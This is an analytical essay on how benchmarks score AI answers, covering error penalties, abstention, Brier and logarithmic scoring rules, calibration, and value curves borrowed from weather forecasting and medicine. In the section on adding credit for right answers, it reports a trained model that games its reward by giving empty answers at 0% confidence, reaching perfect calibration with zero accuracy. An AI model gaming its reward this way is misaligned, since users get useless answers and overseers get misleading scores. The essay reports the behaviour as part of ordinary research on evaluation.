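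Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard with 33, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but scored 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same leaderboard. Artificial Analysis then removed the questions that had become too easy. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 second on the harder version with 48, between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

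A model's rates of right and wrong answers are enough to recompute its score at another penalty. The table does this for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, and for an older pair on the original questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. The error rates below follow from Artificial Analysis' definition of the hallucination rate.

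| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 56 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 57 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 34 | 14 | −67 | −310 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 26 | 10 | −56 | −250 |

At the published penalty of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 8 points. At a penalty of 3, it leads by about 43, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores barely higher than a model that declines every question. The ranking of the older pair reverses between penalties of 1 and 3. Claude Opus 4.5 is the better of the two for a user with α = 0.25, but this user would have been better off using neither.

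Recomputing the score assumes the model would have answered the same questions. Claude Fable 5.1 might well have declined more of them if its instructions had stated a penalty of 3. Its score of 2 is therefore a fair estimate of how well it serves a cautious user who doesn't state their stakes, but it may be too low for one who does.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, because declining every question would have beaten most models in 2025. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. This doesn't seem like a good reason to change the penalty. If declining everything beats most models at λ = 1, then a user with α = 0.5 was better off looking everything up. A penalty of 0.5 would score the models for a different user, one with α = 0.67.

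Grading decisions also matter more when wrong answers are penalized. One example in the AA-Omniscience grading instructions counts "1.5" as wrong where the reference answer is "1.5.0", so an answer that is only incomplete loses a point. In another, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader has to mark the response as not attempted. The hedge therefore scores the same as a bare "I don't know", although a user could probably check two names faster than search without any.

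Some benchmarks for longer tasks treat errors harshly but don't score them below an abstention. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. An agent that submits nothing also gets zero, so an agent with low confidence in its work gains nothing by withholding it. Another of the company's tests, AA-Briefcase, has a tool for abandoning a task, but Artificial Analysis tells agents to use it only when the task is impossible, not to escape difficulty.

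### Why state a threshold instead of estimating harm

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and give examples of how much the harm varies. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator. Overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. To set penalties this way, someone would have to judge how harmful an error would be for every question in a benchmark.

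Kalai and colleagues argue that stating a threshold makes these judgments unnecessary. Developers would struggle to agree on the right penalties if the instructions didn't specify them, much as students might complain about an exam with an undisclosed penalty for errors. They say grading can be objective once the question states the threshold, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary or random. I think they're right about fairness between models.

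But stating the penalty also makes the benchmark measure whether a model can follow a level of caution set by someone else, rather than whether it is cautious enough for the situation.

The proposal's main weakness is that real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Closed rubrics are more like ordinary use in this respect. If the penalties suited each question, these rubrics could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, although the researchers consider it challenging to assess different harms.

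A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess freely when a question comes without one. Models can behave very differently with and without instructions. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when it saw only the question, but 1.5% when the instructions told it to guess. It was cautious by default, but a model that guesses by default could get the same open-rubric scores.

Developers who build products on these models can fill part of this gap. Kalai and colleagues would let them put the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it. The developer of a pharmacy tool could set it at 0.99, so that the pharmacists would not have to mention it. That developer probably knows more about the users' stakes than a benchmark builder does, but still has to choose one threshold for all the users.

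## The case for proper scoring of stated confidence

That developer would not need to choose a threshold if the tool gave a probability with each answer, because each user could apply their own. On this view, a model should answer and state how likely the answer is to be right, and the user should decide whether to rely on it. Developers would then score the stated probability as well as the answer.

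For stated confidence to be useful to users with different stakes, a model must get its best score by reporting its real confidence. If exaggerating earns a better score, its stated confidence will mislead users, even those who know their own stakes well. In 1950, a meteorologist published a score that meets this requirement.

### The Brier score

By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One complaint was that forecasters could game the scoring system by forecasting something other than what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that gives them no reason to do this.

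Applied to AI answers, it works as follows. The model states a confidence q. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is

(q − y)²,

and lower is better. An answer stated at 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model's true belief is p, but it may state any q it likes. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

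The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. Any report other than the honest one therefore adds (q − p)² to the average penalty, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If a benchmark used the unsquared distance between q and y, a model that is 80% sure would receive an average penalty of 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.20 for claiming to be certain.

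Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a forecast of rain or no rain gets twice the score given by the formula above. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace it back at least to work by Good in 1952. The table compares the two scores for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

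| Stated confidence | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Brier on average | Log if right | Log if wrong | Log on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

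Both averages are lowest at 80%, but the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. Overstating 80% as 99% raises the average Brier score by about a fifth and nearly doubles the average logarithmic score. A single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes a model's average logarithmic score infinite, however well it does on the other questions.

There are many other strictly proper scores. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a general recipe for them in 1971, as part of work that, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), used such scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later made the recipe rigorous. Here it helps to count points as rewards, so that higher is better. Draw any curve G(p), for p from 0 to 1, that bends upward all the way along. When the model states q, draw the tangent to the curve at q.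 The tangent's height at p = 1 is the reward for a right answer, and its height at p = 0 is the reward for a wrong one:

right: G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
wrong: G(q) − qG′(q).

If a model's true confidence is p and it states q, its expected score is the height at p of the tangent that touches the curve at q. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the model does best by stating q = p. The curve −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed.

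A confidence target can be constructed the same way, but its curve has straight sections. In units of L, the curve is 0 up to the threshold t and then rises as p − t. Every report above t has the same tangent, so a confidence target is proper but not strictly proper.

The choice among strictly proper scores still matters because they differ in how much weight they give users at each cost-loss ratio. This concern is close to the decision-theoretic approach of *BAS* (2026), which introduces a Behavioral Alignment Score.

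### Why calibration error is not enough

Developers often report calibration error instead of a proper score. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten. They find the gap in each bin between the average stated confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result depends partly on how many bins they use.

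The bigger problem, noted earlier, is that a model can get a calibration error of zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. For example, two models might each be right 60% of the time. The first gives 60% confidence for every answer. The second gives 95% for half of its answers and 25% for the rest, and is right 95% and 25% of the time respectively. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.12. A user with α = 0.5 would rely on every answer from the first model, with an average loss of 0.40 per question. With the second, the same user would check the low-confidence half, reducing the average loss to about 0.28.

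The Brier score picks up this difference because it has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the success rate at each confidence level lies from the overall success rate. Uncertainty is the score from always stating the overall success rate. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. The first model has a resolution of zero, while the second has a resolution of 0.35² ≈ 0.12, which accounts for its better score.

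Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. Judging that also requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each probability, and he thought forecasts near 0 or 1 were generally the most useful. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. A forecast based only on historical averages is calibrated by construction but often isn't sharp.

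Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, give an example with yes-or-no judgments instead of probabilities. They trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of math problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these totals nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had chosen to solve every problem.

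Stated confidence often falls short on both reliability and resolution. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence that reasoning models state with the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The stated numbers were systematically too high and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probe did. So the models' internal activity contained useful information about errors, but users never saw it. Small models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

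### ConfidenceBench

Larger models do better, at least on *ConfidenceBench*, a July 2026 benchmark whose main measure is the Brier score. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, finding particular words in well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

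The last column of the table gives the Brier score each participant would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. These scores are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Participant | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
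| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also depends on how much a model knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude Opus 4.6 despite a larger calibration error, because it got more questions right. The human knew less than either and had nearly the same score, thanks to a better sense of which answers were right. At the other end, users of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done better to ignore its numbers and assume that any answer had a 55% chance of being right.

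The mix of questions probably makes confidence look more informative than it would be in ordinary use, because a model can score fairly well by being confident about arithmetic and doubtful about kiosks. With only 200 questions and one volunteer, the close results at the top are weak evidence about whether people or models are better at judging how confident to be. The models tested are also no longer the leading ones.

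### The model chooses its own event

Scoring AI answers this way raises a problem that scoring weather forecasts doesn't. A forecaster has to give a probability of rain whether or not rain is easy to predict. A language model chooses the answer it will be scored on, so it can choose one whose correctness is easy to predict.

If a model states its honest confidence p that its answer is right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is worst at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right has a better expected score (0.09) than one with a 60% chance (0.24). A model that names Paris as the capital of Australia with 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

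This also affects how to read ConfidenceBench. Its baseline is a random guess among four options, stated at 25% confidence, which has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. A model that correctly narrows the options to two and states 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.25, which is also worse than the baseline, even though its answer is more likely to be right. The same is true of any answer with between a 25% and a 75% chance of being right, if the stated confidence matches that chance. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the five, yet both did better than they would have by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. The benchmark scores a refusal as a random guess at 25%, so refusing also has a better expected score than answering with an honest 50%.

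Brier's original version solves the problem for multiple-choice questions by requiring a probability for every option, so the model no longer chooses what the benchmark scores. On its scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better, a model that gives each of four options 25% has an expected score of 0.75. A model that is honestly 50% sure of one option and divides the rest evenly has a better expected score, 0.67, as it should. This method is impractical for open questions because they have too many possible answers.

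The problem also occurs in practice. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It soon learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score and calibration error were both perfect.

### Adding credit for a right answer

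Damani and colleagues repair the score by adding a point for a right answer. The model's reward is

y − (q − y)²,

and, from the earlier proof, its expected value is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. The 60% answer now gets an average of 0.36, the 10% answer gets 0.01, and the answer certain to be wrong gets 0.

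The reward does not encourage abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0, any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average. This follows from leaving the decision to users, who can treat an answer given with 3% confidence as an "I don't know".

Adding a point for a right answer does not work with every proper score. Damani and colleagues show that the possible gain from the confidence term has to be limited, so that credit for a right answer can outweigh it. The logarithmic score puts no limit on that gain. If a right answer earns one point, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, still scores higher on average than any answer with honestly stated confidence below about 65%. More credit for right answers lowers that threshold, but no finite amount eliminates it.

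In a small guessing game designed to test this, the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. Trained with the logarithmic version, it gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. Trained with the Brier version, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. When trained on ordinary questions, the model with the logarithmic version didn't collapse and was only slightly less accurate than with the Brier version, so the flaw may not always matter in practice.

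For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, examined its own uncertainty and stated a confidence. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, and with a second model trained to judge the first one's answers. They also tested all the models on six other datasets.

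| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA Brier | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error | Other datasets: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, with a second model judging | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
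| Right answers plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. On math problems, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% under ordinary training, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from removing overconfidence. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37, which is exactly what ordinary training produced. Stating 62% confidence in every answer would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.24, and the new method reached 0.21. The new method also helped users tell good answers from bad, but only modestly.

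The calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A model can also look well calibrated on average by luck. The ordinarily trained model did so on CommonsenseQA, because its stated confidence is 85% to 100% on everything and every method got about 90% of that dataset right.

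They also tried training a model with half a point for abstaining, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. When they asked it for probabilities on HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.31, not much better than with ordinary training. This would be expected if a threshold teaches a model only whether an answer falls above or below it. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because this method never trained the model to state a number.

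### Scoring belief in "I don't know"

A different approach is to consider the probabilities a model gives to all the options, including "I don't know". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, compares two models that each put 40% on the right answer. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", while the second puts 21% and 39% on them. Burns argues that the first is more dangerous, but a Brier score that treated "I don't know" as another wrong option would give them similar scores, 0.53 and 0.54.

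The Distributional Correctness Score separates them. If c is the probability on the right answer, w the total on wrong answers and k the probability on "I don't know", the score is

(c − w)(1 − k).

The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one, with 0 for complete abstention. The first model gets −0.19 and the second 0.12. Users can also weight w more heavily than c, and the ratio of the two weights then acts as the error penalty λ.

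Burns applied the score to 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and six models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

Burns takes the negative scores as evidence that models tend to hallucinate, but the scores also depend on the number of options. A model that divides its belief evenly among the options and gives nothing to "I don't know" scores −0.5 when there are four options and 0 when there are two. On COPA and PIQA, which have two options, all six models scored slightly above zero.

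The Distributional Correctness Score is not proper. Suppose a model believes one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Its expected score is 0.04 if it reports those probabilities, but 0.20 if it puts everything on the likelier answer. When its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, it maximizes its expected score by putting everything on "I don't know". A model trained to maximize the score would therefore behave as it would under an error penalty of 1, and users could no longer tell from its probabilities how sure it was.

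Burns makes this choice deliberately, arguing that it is meaningless to ask a model how often each option is correct because the questions, unlike tomorrow's weather, have fixed answers. Damani and colleagues note that a model with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain whether its answer is right, even though the answer is already either right or wrong. A pharmacist is in the same position and needs to know whether answers like this one are right 60% of the time or 99%.

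## The case for scoring value user by user

A strictly proper score rewards a model for reporting its actual confidence. Meteorologists regard this as only one way a forecast can be good. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes consistency, quality and value. Proper scores encourage consistency, which is agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is agreement between forecasts and the weather that follows. Value is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions.

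Accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score measure a forecast's quality but not its value, which also depends on the user. Suppose a new forecasting system correctly replaces a 40% chance of rain with 20% on some days and 60% on others. The raisin grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.03 covers the crop at all three figures, so the improvement is worth nothing to the grower. An event organizer with a ratio of 0.5 used to take the risk on all of those days but will now hire a tent on the 60% days, and so gains substantially from the same improvement.

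On this view, an evaluation should report how much a system saves users at every cost-loss ratio, so that each user can look up the result for their own ratio.

### The value curve

The simplest curves are for yes-or-no forecasts. The base rate o is how often the event happens. The hit rate H is the share of events that the forecasts predicted, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-events for which they wrongly predicted one. A user who protects after every "yes" pays α for each precaution and loses 1 for each missed event, in units of L. The average expense is

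E = α[Ho + F(1 − o)] + (1 − H)o.

Richardson compares this with two other users. One has no forecast and knows only the base rate. This user can always protect, at an expense of α, or never protect, at an expense of o, and chooses whichever is cheaper. The other has perfect forecasts, protects only when the event is coming and pays αo. Relative economic value is the saving from the real forecasts as a share of the saving from perfect ones:

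V = [min(α, o) − E] / [min(α, o) − αo].

Perfect forecasts have a value of 1. A value of 0 means the user would do just as well knowing only the base rate, and if the value is negative, the user should ignore the forecasts. Palmer and Richardson point out that this scale converts easily to money. If perfect forecasts would save a company $1 million a year, forecasts with a value of 0.4 would save it $400,000.

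Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. The forecasts predict rain on 25 days and are right on 15 of them, so H = 15/30 = 0.5 and F = 10/70 ≈ 0.14. The table gives total expenses over the 100 days.

| α | Base rate only | With the forecasts | With perfect forecasts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 17.5 | 3 | −1.07 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 22.5 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 25 | 12 | 0.28 |
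| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 35 | 24 | −0.83 |

The value peaks when α equals the base rate, o = 0.3, where the formula gives V = H − F, or about 0.36 here. Without a forecast, always protecting would cost this user the same as never protecting, so neither is a good default. Users with a much lower α can protect every day at little cost, and those with a much higher α lose little by never protecting.

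A yes-or-no forecast helps only users whose ratio lies between the frequency of rain after a dry forecast and the frequency after a wet one. It rained on 15 of the 75 days with a dry forecast, or 20%, and on 60% of the days with a wet one, so these forecasts help only users with ratios between 0.2 and 0.6. A user with α = 0.1 should protect even after a dry forecast, since a 20% chance of rain is still too high, while a user with α = 0.8 shouldn't protect even after a wet one.

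These figures roughly follow a real curve. Richardson examined single forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winter of 2001–02. The forecasts predicted five days ahead whether places in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics would get more than 1 mm of rain or snow in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, and users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value.

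### Why probabilities serve more users

In 1977, Murphy compared three kinds of forecast in the cost-loss model. Climatological forecasts give only the base rate, categorical forecasts give a yes or no, and probability forecasts give a percentage. He found that reliable (well-calibrated) probability forecasts are worth at least as much as the other two to every user.

The reasoning is simple when the yes-or-no forecasts come from the same probabilities. On days with a reliable forecast probability of q, a user who follows the cost-loss rule pays the smaller of α and q on average. A user who follows a fixed policy, or a yes-or-no forecast based on someone else's cut-off, pays either α or q on average on those days, so never less.

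This reasoning depends on the forecasts being reliable. If it rains on only 10% of the days with a forecast of 30%, a user with α = 0.2 will protect on those days at an expense of 0.2, when doing nothing would have cost 0.1 on average. With enough days like these, the user would have done better using the base rate alone.

ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the chance of rain is 30%. Richardson found that the ensemble was worth more than the single forecast to every user, and had some value over a much wider range of ratios. This held only if users chose their own cut-offs. A 20% cut-off for everyone suited users with low ratios, but users with much higher ratios protected too often and lost value.

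Better forecasts also don't help everyone equally. In an idealized study, Richardson found that increasing an ensemble from 10 to 50 members generally helped users, but for a rare event, going beyond 50 mainly helped users with low ratios. An ensemble of 50 can only give probabilities in steps of 2%, which is too coarse for someone who needs to tell a 1% chance from a 2% one. The pharmacist has the same problem with a model that never distinguishes 98% confidence from 99.5%.

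### Value curves for AI weather models

Developers of AI weather models have adopted value curves as a standard test. In 2021, *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* reported both value curves and the preferences of expert meteorologists for a system that predicts rain over the next hour or two.

The best-known example is GenCast, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared it with ECMWF's ensemble, then the leading operational system. The paper used value curves because people often need to prepare for extreme weather when its probability is still low, and the Brier score doesn't capture skill at low probabilities well. The forecasts tested were for temperatures and wind speeds above 99.99% of past values for the place and season. GenCast had the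 higher value at every cost-loss ratio, except where neither system beat the base rate. The results for tropical cyclone tracks were similar. Because GenCast was better for every user whom either system could help, choosing between the two doesn't require deciding which users matter most.

*GenCast* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the gains with two hypothetical users. One can prepare for a heatwave at a twentieth of the loss it would cause, and for that user GenCast's day-ahead forecasts had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's. The other can prepare for a cyclone at a hundredth of the loss, and for that user GenCast's value was 11% higher than ECMWF's one day ahead, 38% higher three days ahead and 106% higher five days ahead. A single average over users or lead times would have hidden most of this pattern.

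*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, a successor to GenCast. On cyclone tracks, FGN had a higher value than GenCast at almost every ratio where either was useful. The gain was largest for users with low ratios who need several days' notice. On extreme heat, the two models were about equal.

The clearest comparison of a single forecast with probabilities comes from Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*. They turned Aardvark Weather, an AI model that gives one forecast, into an ensemble of 49 and tested both versions on unusually high and low values of temperature, wind and pressure. One day ahead, the single forecast was useful only to users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful to those with ratios between about 0.01 and 0.89.

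The less accurate forecast was sometimes more valuable. For temperatures two to four days ahead at weather stations in the Pacific, the ensemble's average forecast was up to 13% less accurate than the single forecast, but the ensemble had the higher peak value. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the system that was less useful to many users.

For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the ensemble was useful for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, and the single forecast for ratios from 0.08 to 0.28. Users with ratios between 0.25 and 0.28 were therefore better off with the single forecast. Murphy's result doesn't rule this out, because the ensemble was slightly overconfident about wind at the stations and so didn't fully meet his condition.

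Studies also differ in how they assume users act on a forecast. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, tries every cut-off for each cost-loss ratio and reports the one that gave the highest value. This shows what the forecasts could be worth to a user who has learned to correct for the forecasts' errors. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) assumes that users act whenever the stated probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio, so a misleading probability lowers the value. The models it compared struggled to help users with ratios below 0.01 on rain and wind speed. This second, stricter test seems more suitable for AI answers, since few people keep a record of how often a chatbot's "90%" turns out to be right.

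A value curve also requires counts of hits, misses and false alarms, which not every evaluation has. An online tool from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) estimates what different weather models would save an electric utility, an event planner or a rocket launch team. It uses the typical size of each model's errors instead, and assumes that a model with smaller errors captures a larger fraction of the possible savings. NCAR warns that the results are rough. For example, the method can't show that one model is better for users with low ratios and another for users with high ones, because the fraction of savings it assigns to each model doesn't depend on the ratio.

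### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers arrived at a very similar method. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for evaluating tests and models that predict disease. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that accounted for consequences, unlike calibration and other statistical measures, but was easier to use than a full decision analysis.

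A doctor or patient first picks a threshold probability, which is the lowest chance of disease at which they would want to intervene, for instance with a biopsy. Call it s. The net benefit of a model at that threshold is

net benefit = (share of patients correctly selected) − [s/(1 − s)] × (share wrongly selected),

where both shares are of all patients. With a threshold of 10%, the multiplier is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. Researchers plot net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds and compare it with intervening on everyone and on no one, much as meteorologists compare a forecast with always and never protecting.

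*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the statistics of the method, illustrates why doctors need it. Nam and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. Given a random patient with cancer and another without, one model rated the patient with cancer as riskier 67% of the time, and the other did so 61% of the time. The first model was therefore better at ranking patients by risk, but its probabilities were partly miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from either fact whether using that model would lead to better decisions about biopsies. Net benefit measures this for each level of risk at which a doctor might choose to order a biopsy.

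The medical threshold s is the cost-loss ratio under another name, and net benefit is a rescaled expense:

net benefit = (o − E)/(1 − α).

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves an equivalent result. At any one ratio, o and α are the same for every model, so the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expense. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) proves that this model also does best on a version of the Brier score restricted to one threshold.

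Net benefit is even more closely related to the scores of some AI benchmarks. If relying on an answer replaces intervening, and the answer being right replaces having the disease, then the threshold is t and net benefit is the share of right answers minus t/(1 − t) times the share of wrong ones. This is exactly the score of a benchmark with a penalty λ = t/(1 − t) for errors, so a benchmark with a single penalty gives one point on a decision curve.

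### A value curve for AI answers

The earlier comparison of GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini already used the expense of someone who relies on every answer and looks up whatever the model declines:

expense = α × abstention rate + wrong-answer rate.

The alternative is to look everything up, at an expense of α.

The baseline here is this alternative, rather than the base rate that meteorologists use, because models differ in how often they are wrong. If it rains on 30% of days, every forecasting system faces the same 30%. In the AI version, the event is the model's own error, so a better model has a lower base rate.

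Using the meteorologists' formula unchanged would therefore compare each model with itself. Suppose one model gets 98 of 100 questions right but gives no sign of which two are wrong. Another gets only 50 right but marks all its errors, and nothing else, as doubtful. For a user with α = 0.5, the first model has a relative economic value of 0, since the user can do no better than rely on every answer. The second has a value of 1, since its marks are perfect. Yet the user's expense is 0.02 with the first model and 0.25 with the second. The expense of looking everything up is 0.5 with either model, so it is a fair baseline for comparing them.

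It is also what people would do without the model. A road authority without a forecast can choose never to grit, but a person with a question and no AI answer has no equivalent option, because they have nothing to rely on.

The saving as a share of the cost of looking everything up is

(α − expense)/α = right-answer rate − λ × wrong-answer rate.

The curve of this saving therefore contains the model's score at every possible error penalty, provided the model's answers don't change with the penalty.

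### Gemini 3 Pro with and without the consistency check

In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, models answered factual questions with and without a consistency check. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro without a stated penalty imply that, without the check, it got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, and declined 1%. With the check, it got 61% right and 9% wrong, and declined 30%. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of α, the average loss per question is 0.28 + 0.01α without the check and 0.09 + 0.30α with it.

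| α | Without the check | With the check | Looking everything up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The check helps users with α below about 0.66 and harms those with α above it. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true threshold could be 0.02 or 0.03 higher or lower.

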